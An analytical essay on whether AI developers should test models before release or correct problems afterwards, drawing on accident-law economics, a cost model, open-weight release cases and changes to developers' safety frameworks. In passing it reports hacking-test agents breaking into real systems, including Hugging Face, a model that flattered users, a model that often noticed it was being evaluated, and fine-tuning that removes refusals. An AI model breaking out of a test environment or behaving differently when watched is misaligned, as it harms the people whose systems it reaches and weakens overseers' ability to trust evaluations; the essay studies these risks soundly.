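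Without these protections, more testing can cause more harm. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. If a developer ran 300,000 hacking tests under the same conditions to look for a one-in-100,000 failure, it could expect about 13 runs to do so. Longer runs can also add to the danger. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies when they spent more effort on reasoning.

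Most tests, such as sending a chatbot harmful requests and grading its replies, carry far less of this risk, so it doesn't justify shortening reviews in general. Skipping hacking tests wouldn't make the public safer either, because the developer might not learn what its model could do until a customer had used it in an attack.

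## When is it better to check first than to correct afterwards?

Most pre-release tests endanger nobody, but they all take time, during which people go without a product that may be harmless. A developer that launches at once avoids this delay but has to find and correct any serious problem while people are using the product. Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, where a government can set safety rules in advance or let victims sue afterwards.

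### Safety rules and lawsuits

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) compares two ways of controlling risk. Regulation requires precautions before an accident happens. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to be careful. Shavell identifies four factors that determine which works better.

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A firm often understands better than any official how its factory could go wrong, and liability lets the firm use that knowledge to choose its own precautions. If the authority knows more, perhaps because it has studied a chemical that each firm handles only occasionally, it can tell firms what to do.

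It also matters whether the firm could pay for the harm. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $100,000. It would refuse to spend $200,000 on a precaution that removed the risk.

Victims may also not sue, because the harm is hard to trace or each of them loses too little to bother. If they sue in only half of cases, the expected payment in the example falls to $50,000.

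The last factor is administrative cost. Courts get involved mainly after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too.

Shavell concluded that societies are broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. But *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither lawsuits nor regulation was always better and that using both was generally best. A regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for firms that could do little harm and too lax for those that could do a lot. The threat of a lawsuit can push the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

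### Why the two can complement each other

Shavell's argument depends on some firms escaping suit or being unable to pay. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a reason for using both regulation and liability that applies even if every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that its precautions were inadequate, and the firm can't be sure in advance how much precaution the court will require.

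In an earlier draft (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987), the firm chooses its level of precaution, *x*, to minimise *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*), where *C*(*x*) is the cost of the precaution, *A*(*x*) is the expected harm from accidents, and *R*(*x*) is the chance that a court would find the precaution inadequate. The socially best level of precaution minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*), because victims suffer the harm whether or not the firm has to pay.

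For example, suppose a firm already takes the level of precaution that is best for society, where spending another $1 would prevent $1 of expected harm. If a court has a 50% chance of finding the firm liable, the extra dollar saves it 50 cents in expected damages. The dollar also makes a finding of liability slightly less likely. If the remaining expected harm is $100 and the chance of liability falls by 0.1 percentage points, the firm saves another 10 cents. It saves only 60 cents in total for the dollar it spends, so it will take too little care. If courts were more predictable, the same dollar might lower the chance of liability by a full percentage point. The firm would then save $1.50 in total, and it would take too much care.

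A safety regulation can correct the first problem. The firm knows that a court won't accept less than the legal minimum. A higher minimum therefore makes any given level of precaution more likely to fall short in court, so the firm takes more care. Since the firm goes beyond the minimum on its own, the best minimum is generally below the best level of precaution. However, if liability already makes firms too careful, adding regulation makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needed one more premise, which they considered mild.

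Kolstad and colleagues suggest that regulation might be used alone if a lawsuit has no chance of succeeding. This could happen when a harm is so new that nobody understands its consequences, though people suspect they could be catastrophic.

### What carries over to an AI developer

These papers are about law, where regulators and courts put pressure on a firm from outside. A developer that tests its own model is setting a rule for itself, and it doesn't compensate anyone when it bans a user or patches a filter. Developers therefore can't use these papers to determine how much to review.

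Two of Shavell's factors still apply well when the user takes the firm's place, and they weaken reactive enforcement for the same reasons that they weaken liability. A ban is supposed to discourage misuse, much as a lawsuit discourages carelessness. But the most a developer can usually take from a thief is an account, which is worth very little compared with a stolen database. The thief may also escape detection or come back under another name.

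Whether to check first also depends on when the developer can learn about a flaw. Testers can find a flaw before launch if they can provoke it on demand, but the developer may have to wait for the public to find one that depends on a use nobody has imagined.

The argument about administrative cost applies only partly to AI models, since a developer has to run classifiers and employ reviewers whether or not anyone misuses the model. The result from Kolstad and colleagues applies least, because it depends on how a firm guesses what a court will decide.

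### A simple cost model

A developer can compare the two approaches by estimating the harm and benefit of each. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers. Both harm and benefit are measured in days of the benefit the product provides.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the product has a serious flaw | 0.2 |
| *q* | Chance that review finds the flaw, if there is one | 0.5 |
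| *h* | Harm per day while the flaw is live | 10 |
| *d* | Days until the developer corrects it after release | 11 |
| *r* | Days that review delays the launch | 7 |
| *b* | Benefit lost per day of delay | 1 |

If the developer launches at once, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *d*, or 22. If it reviews the product first, it loses 7 in delayed benefits, and the flaws that review misses still cause expected harm of 11, so the total is 18. Review is therefore better by 4. In general, it pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the delay:

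*p* × *q* × *h* × *d* > *r* × *b*

In the example, the left side is 11 and the right side is 7. The next table shows how the left side changes with *d* and *q*. Review is worthwhile wherever the left side is above 7.

| Days until correction | Review finds 25% of flaws | Finds 50% | Finds 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 11 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

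If review finds half of all flaws (*q* = 0.5), correcting afterwards is better when the developer can correct a flaw in less than seven days. If correction takes 11 days (*d* = 11), correcting afterwards is better when review finds less than about 32% of flaws. A developer that gets better at enforcement therefore has less reason to delay its launches, and one with weak tests gains little by running them for longer.

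*q* is small when failures are rare. Running 10,000 tests has only about a 10% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests, so *q* would be about 0.1 and the left side would be 2.2. Review would then be worthwhile only if the harm per day were more than three times as high.

The developer could also review for less than a full week. Suppose a one-day check would find 40% of serious flaws, and six more days would raise this to 50%. The first day would prevent expected harm of 8.8 at a cost of 1, while the next six would prevent only another 2.2 at a cost of 6. The developer should therefore launch after the one-day check, even though a full week of review would also be better than none.

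This may describe the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew about five days after its rollout began. If *d* is 5 and the other numbers are unchanged, a week's delay would not have been worthwhile, but a one-day test for flattery would have been. The case for checking Grok's image editor was much stronger, because the editor produced an estimated 270,000 sexualised images a day and a few test prompts would probably have exposed the fault.

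The model leaves out several factors that make correction after release a worse option than it appears in the formula. Harm may grow each day as more people learn about a flaw, and a patch may fix only part of it. A rollback also removes the new version's improvements. Checking first also delays the release less if staff can run the tests while they finish other work on the product.

### Who bears the cost

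So far the model has weighted everyone's harm equally. Suppose the developer bears all of the loss from the delay but only a share *s* of the harm, while users and bystanders bear the rest. Review is then in the developer's interest only when *s* × *p* × *q* × *h* × *d* is greater than *r* × *b*.

In the example, 11 × *s* must therefore be more than 7. A developer that bears less than about 64% of the harm will do better by launching at once, although review would be better for society. If the developer bears a quarter of the harm, 11 × *s* is only 2.75, and a week's review would benefit the developer only if the flaw would otherwise stay live for more than 28 days.

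The developer could have no bad intent, estimate all six numbers correctly, and still review too little. Shavell found the same problem with firms that can't pay or don't get sued. Anything that makes the developer pay for more of the harm reduces the problem. It also shrinks if users bear some of the loss from delay, because the developer then loses less by waiting.

### The case for learning from release

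Defenders of staged release see it as an option between a long review and an immediate launch to everyone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should often ask "which release channel is appropriate rather than whether to release at all". They say that staged release, access for vetted researchers and controlled downloads "preserve many of the benefits of openness" without the full risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

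OpenAI argues for iterative deployment mainly as a way to learn from unexpected uses, such as the medical spam it found on GPT-3. The cost model shows why this can work. Suppose the developer gives the product to 1% of users for a week, and their use exposes 80% of serious flaws, compared with 50% in the laboratory. The trial causes expected harm of only 0.14. Delaying the product for everyone else adds 6.93, and the flaws that the trial misses add 4.4, for a total of about 11.5, compared with 18 for review alone and 22 for an immediate launch. The advantage comes from the assumption that real use reveals more than testing does, which is plausible for unforeseen uses but less so for a flaw that testers can look for directly.

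The calculation also assumes that 1% of users do 1% of the harm. This is reasonable for flattery or spam, but not when a single early harm could be enormous. If a product has 100 million users, a random 1% is a million people, and only one of them would have to exploit a flaw that helps someone build a biological weapon. By the time the developer learns of the flaw, it may be too late for a patch to help.

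For such harms, the calculation should use *H*, the total harm that follows from the first misuse, instead of *h* × *d*, so the speed of correction no longer affects the result. If *H* is 10,000 and the chance of the flaw is only 1%, a review that finds the flaw half the time prevents expected harm of 50, far more than the 7 lost to a week's delay.

The case for checking first is also stronger when nobody can undo the harm, even if the harm is smaller. If a flaw exposes someone's medical records, the developer can fix the flaw within an hour but can't make strangers forget what they read.

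*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank CFG, argues, as defenders of staged release do, that tests miss dangers that appear only in use. It points out that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch despite earlier testing. But unlike those defenders, it concludes that governments should step in before developers build the riskiest systems. That follows only if the harm would be irreversible or too large to risk even once. For ordinary flaws, the limits of testing are a good reason to release slowly and watch closely.

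A developer can make the first stage less dangerous by choosing who takes part. Ten security companies under contract are much less likely to include an attacker than a million random users, but they will also think of fewer unusual uses. A trial with trusted partners is therefore better when the concern is severe misuse, and a random trial is better for finding out how ordinary people will use the product.

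### Open-weight models

The case for checking first is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot ban accounts or recall the model after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that this loss of control is permanent. A developer can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

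Developers can't rely on built-in refusals after releasing an open-weight model, because users can train them away. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly retrained to lack safeguards. An attacker doesn't need to know how to do this, since one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone.

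In the cost model, *d* no longer depends on the developer, but it can still be finite. If another company would publish an equally capable model five months later anyway, the early release adds only about 150 days of harm. With the other numbers unchanged, review would then prevent expected harm of 150, and a two-week delay would cost 14.

Delaying the release of open weights also delays their benefits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated the attack with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because safeguards had made leading American models decline to help. Open weights also let people run a model on private data and study it in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. But a developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so waiting keeps both options open.

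Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version somebody else could make from it, and should set a stricter limit on its dangerous abilities than for a hosted model.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure that most dangerous version before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model like it from scratch. They then retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as this attacker might.

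In the first stage, rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. This stage was not difficult, so the model's trained refusals would not have stopped a competent attacker.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 challenges from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

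OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

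The biology training made a substantial difference, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about creating biological threats, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it did worse than the company's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, except on one test where it scored a point higher. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing.

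After the hacking training, the model's scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay hidden inside a company's network.

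OpenAI released gpt-oss after its safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, and o3 was a useful comparison because OpenAI had already assessed it. Still, the result is only an estimate of the worst case, which a real attacker could exceed. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the dangerous biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker can also use methods invented years after the release. The comparison with rival models is biased in the opposite direction, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so underestimated what an attacker could do with the others.

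Comparing a model only with its rivals can let small increases in risk add up. If each new open-weight model is 5% more dangerous than the last, and every developer accepts that increase, the danger roughly doubles after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

### Reviews of newer open-weight models

Few developers seem to test open-weight models thoroughly. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four approaches to evaluating these models and looked for them in 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but outsiders can't rely on those.

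Governments have tested some models themselves. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was well behind the leading AI models in hacking ability. It did not run code of its choice on a target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. However, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then published the weights (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

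The assessment was useful but narrow. It covered only hacking, and the two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also measured what Kimi K3 could do as released, whereas OpenAI had measured what gpt-oss could do after an attacker modified it.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. This gave defenders a head start and was a real sacrifice for a company that competes on openness. But Z.ai set the length of the delay before the tests were complete, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever the results. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people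 used or modified the model after release.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days later that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports his warning, says the alarm may be exaggerated and cites the Kimi K3 results. But those results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because it scored 54.4% on the same set of hacking tasks in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3's weights.

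GLM-5.3 also shows how hard it is to estimate the worst case. OpenAI's researchers had found that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. But a year later, according to the model card *GLM-5.3*, further training alone raised the score on the hacking tasks from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model. Z.ai says the ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with similar skills and resources could have attempted the same thing.

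## Does commercial pressure push developers from review towards enforcement?

A developer that pays for only part of the harm its products cause has a reason to review them too little, and competition can strengthen that reason. Suppose two companies are about to launch equally good models, and one delays its launch by a week to run more tests. The public loses little from the delay, because people can use the other company's model in the meantime. But the company that waits loses more than it would without a rival, because it may lose a week of sales to the other company and some customers may never come back.

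The effect on real launches is harder to measure because developers seldom publish how long they tested a model or how they chose the launch date. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The companies' written rules are easier to check, and they have changed a good deal since early 2025.

### How long the tests take

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch.

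Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a source who said testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 only after two months of tests. If testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it each day, they would find it about 95% of the time in six months but only about 11% of the time in one week. To reach 95% in a week, they would have to work about 26 times faster.

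OpenAI replied that automation had let it shorten the process. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software can put thousands of fixed questions to a model overnight, so a 26-fold speedup is plausible for that kind of test. It is much less plausible for red teaming, where a person has to think of an attack that nobody has tried. But OpenAI probably spent some of GPT-4's six months inventing tests that it could reuse for later models.

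Automation doesn't address all of the complaints. OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to test whether someone could adapt them for dangerous work, such as making biological weapons, but according to the newspaper it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result from this kind of test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also worked on snapshots taken before training ended, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the snapshots were nearly identical to the final models. That is only partly reassuring, because a few changes that each looked beneficial together made GPT-4o sycophantic later that month.

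OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal reprinted, the company invited employees to a launch party before its tests for catastrophic risks had begun. Testers then squeezed those tests into a single week to meet a date that the company's leaders had set. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described these events anonymously.

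A representative of the OpenAI team that ran the tests agreed that they had taken one week but said that was enough. The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The representative and company leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

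With the fallback, OpenAI could expect to have a tested version to launch whatever the results, which makes the party look less reckless. But the fallback also protected the launch date, because the tests could change which version came out, while a delay would have needed a separate decision. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, that it would have limited time to analyse them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future. Less than a year after that launch, the Financial Times' sources again described tests that lasted days.

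| Model | Reported testing time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Anonymous people |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Three anonymous people, confirmed by OpenAI's representative |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Anonymous people |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Three days for one outside tester | Apollo Research, the tester |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that review shrank from six months to three days. Apollo was only one of several groups that tested Astra, and OpenAI ran many tests of its own. Still, three days is very short for the kind of testing Apollo does. Apollo found that Astra often mentioned being evaluated, which made the results hard to interpret. A tester who discovers this on the second day has little time to design a better test.

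### Persuasion moves from testing to monitoring

In April 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on testing for severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and "ongoing investigations of misuse of our products". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) likewise describes a move to terms of service and monitoring after release. This is the clearest documented case of a developer moving a whole type of harm from review to enforcement.

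OpenAI attributed the change to its definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. This reasoning resembles the general argument for correcting some harms afterwards, because a developer that can stop a propaganda campaign before it spreads has less need to prevent every attempt.

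Known influence operations give OpenAI's decision some support, since their operators often ask only for ordinary editing or translation. But a developer can test whether a model is persuasive, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes harmful manipulation. It sets what the company calls an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. Google competes with OpenAI for many of the same customers, so competition alone didn't force OpenAI's choice.

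OpenAI repeated its position in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements. The *Framework* again lists manipulation as a serious risk, but it sets out detailed tiers for hacking and weapons and none for manipulation. OpenAI wrote that monitoring and similar measures are the best way to address many of these risks, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

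The 2025 framework also changed how OpenAI tests for the dangers it still tracks. OpenAI wanted "scalable capability evaluations that work well for a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model covered by the framework goes through these automated tests. If the scores stay below levels OpenAI set in advance, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

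Ordering a deep dive only when automated tests flag a possible danger saves time, and little is lost if those tests tend to raise false alarms. If they tend to miss dangers, nobody may order the deep dive that would reveal the mistake. OpenAI also planned periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which is a sensible precaution if the deep dives are frequent enough.

Not every change loosened the rules. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category and promised to halt development of any model that reached the highest level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. It dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no practical part in its work. Goldman and Kahn point out that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release a model above medium risk. It can now release a model at the "High" level if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the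 risk of severe harm. The two rules could lead to similar decisions, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether safeguards are sufficient than whether a model has exceeded a named level.

### When a rival takes more risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let rivals' behaviour affect what they require of themselves. The idea is that withholding a dangerous ability achieves little if people can get it elsewhere.

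Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, and the change would have to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

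If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and those on a rival's equally capable model blocked 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk might not prevent such a large drop, since attackers could already use the rival's model. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standard for everyone who follows this rule. But two companies that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other, because each has to stay more protective than the other.

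Google DeepMind allows external deployment "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". When deciding, the company can consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't make this conditional on announcing the adjustment and staying ahead of the rival.

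Anthropic's change was larger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

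Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than the accounts of testing time, because the company gave the reason itself. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise in anticipation of a difficult choice.

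Anthropic kept some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

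Neither promise covers what seems to be the most likely situation, a close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but that leaves the decision open until pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update to the policy yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have abandoned under pressure was already worth less than it seemed, and the company was open about the change. It still plans to maintain or strengthen its protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors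 do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule before release | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks | Company plans of its own, plus industry recommendations it may not follow alone | An internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | May lower its own, under three conditions | May rely heavily on this only if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve | May judge that its own release adds little risk |
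| Manipulation | Usage rules and monitoring | No threshold in this policy | Exploratory threshold |

At each company, the insiders who feel commercial pressure most directly also make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, finds that the company improved its framework, partly by adding thresholds for less extreme dangers, but still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

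### What developers publish

A developer in a hurry can also launch first and publish its safety report later. xAI did this with Grok 4, publishing the report more than a month after it released the model. In such cases the company may have skipped the tests or may only have been slow to write them up, and customers used Grok 4 for weeks without being able to check which.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for launching. It may summarise or redact this information. Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

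Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model. It still issues system cards for new models, and it has to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. Anthropic aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards. To make that easier, it decided in July 2026 that a report could describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication.

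Anthropic also cited thoroughness in October 2024, when it extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It wrote that the shorter interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". More frequent tests aren't always better ones, but a longer interval also suits a company that wants to release models quickly.

Outside testers could make up for some of what developers leave out, but their contracts limit when they can publish. OpenAI has to approve what its outside testers publish about an unreleased model. In one contract excerpt OpenAI has published, the confidentiality terms don't cover non-commercial research on versions that are already public. So independent criticism is easiest to publish after the launch, when it can still lead to a patch but is too late to stop the release.

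### Where review has grown

Some reviews have become stricter under the same competition. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) reports that the company paused certain frontier training and began rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. These decisions suggest that speed is not the company's only concern.

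By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again "before reaching such a level with any model". Instead, it rewrote its rules when it already had a model that might have reached that level and that it wanted to sell. The new rules may still be good, but a company in that position has an obvious interest in rules that its new model can satisfy.

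Accounts also differ on who does this work at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganisation could weaken review or merely move the same people, so the dispute is weak evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models.

Developers have delayed or restricted other releases for safety reasons. Anthropic initially withheld Claude Mythos from the public, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. OpenAI has also expanded its external testing since GPT-4. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that begin during research, when models are confined to isolated environments, and continue with alignment tests and close monitoring when staff start using the models. Such review starts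 earlier than the pre-launch tests that OpenAI had to rush in 2024.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

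An agreement like this could address the problem Anthropic described in February. A company that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses far fewer if its rivals have to meet the same condition. The proposal also fits Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them can show that they have contained the risk.

The companies would still need a way to measure the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company under pressure could keep its perplexity scores within the limit while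 its models became more dangerous. The proposal is evidence that OpenAI's leaders recognise the problem, but it hasn't yet delayed any launch.

### Pressure or efficiency?

Competition has probably shortened some reviews. OpenAI's representative agreed that the schedule for GPT-4o was too tight, and Anthropic named competition as a reason for giving up its unilateral promise. The claim that o3's tests were inadequate has weaker support because it depends on eight anonymous sources. That is a good number for such a story, but staff unhappy with the tests are more likely to call a reporter than satisfied staff.

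Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, described safety work that was "rushed and not very solid". Their accounts support the anonymous ones, but neither measured whether the rushed tests missed anything.

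The California Attorney General blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". As plaintiff, the state alleges this "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has not yet proved it. The attack happened during a test, so if the state is right, pressure for growth made OpenAI's testing more dangerous, which is a different problem from replacing tests with enforcement.

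To blame a harm on a short review, one has to identify something that a longer review would have found. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update, for example, came out less than two weeks after the Financial Times report. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and running the same tests for another month would not have added one. With more time, the company might have investigated its testers' doubts, or it might only have collected more good scores.

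There is less evidence that pressure moves developers *towards enforcement*. Developers ban more accounts than they used to, but they may also have more users and better detectors, so the increase doesn't show that bans are replacing tests. Persuasion is the one case in which a developer, OpenAI, put in writing that it was switching from review to enforcement, and it had a reasonable argument unrelated to competition. For hacking, the pattern in 2026 is closer to the opposite, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both added tests and restrictions before release.

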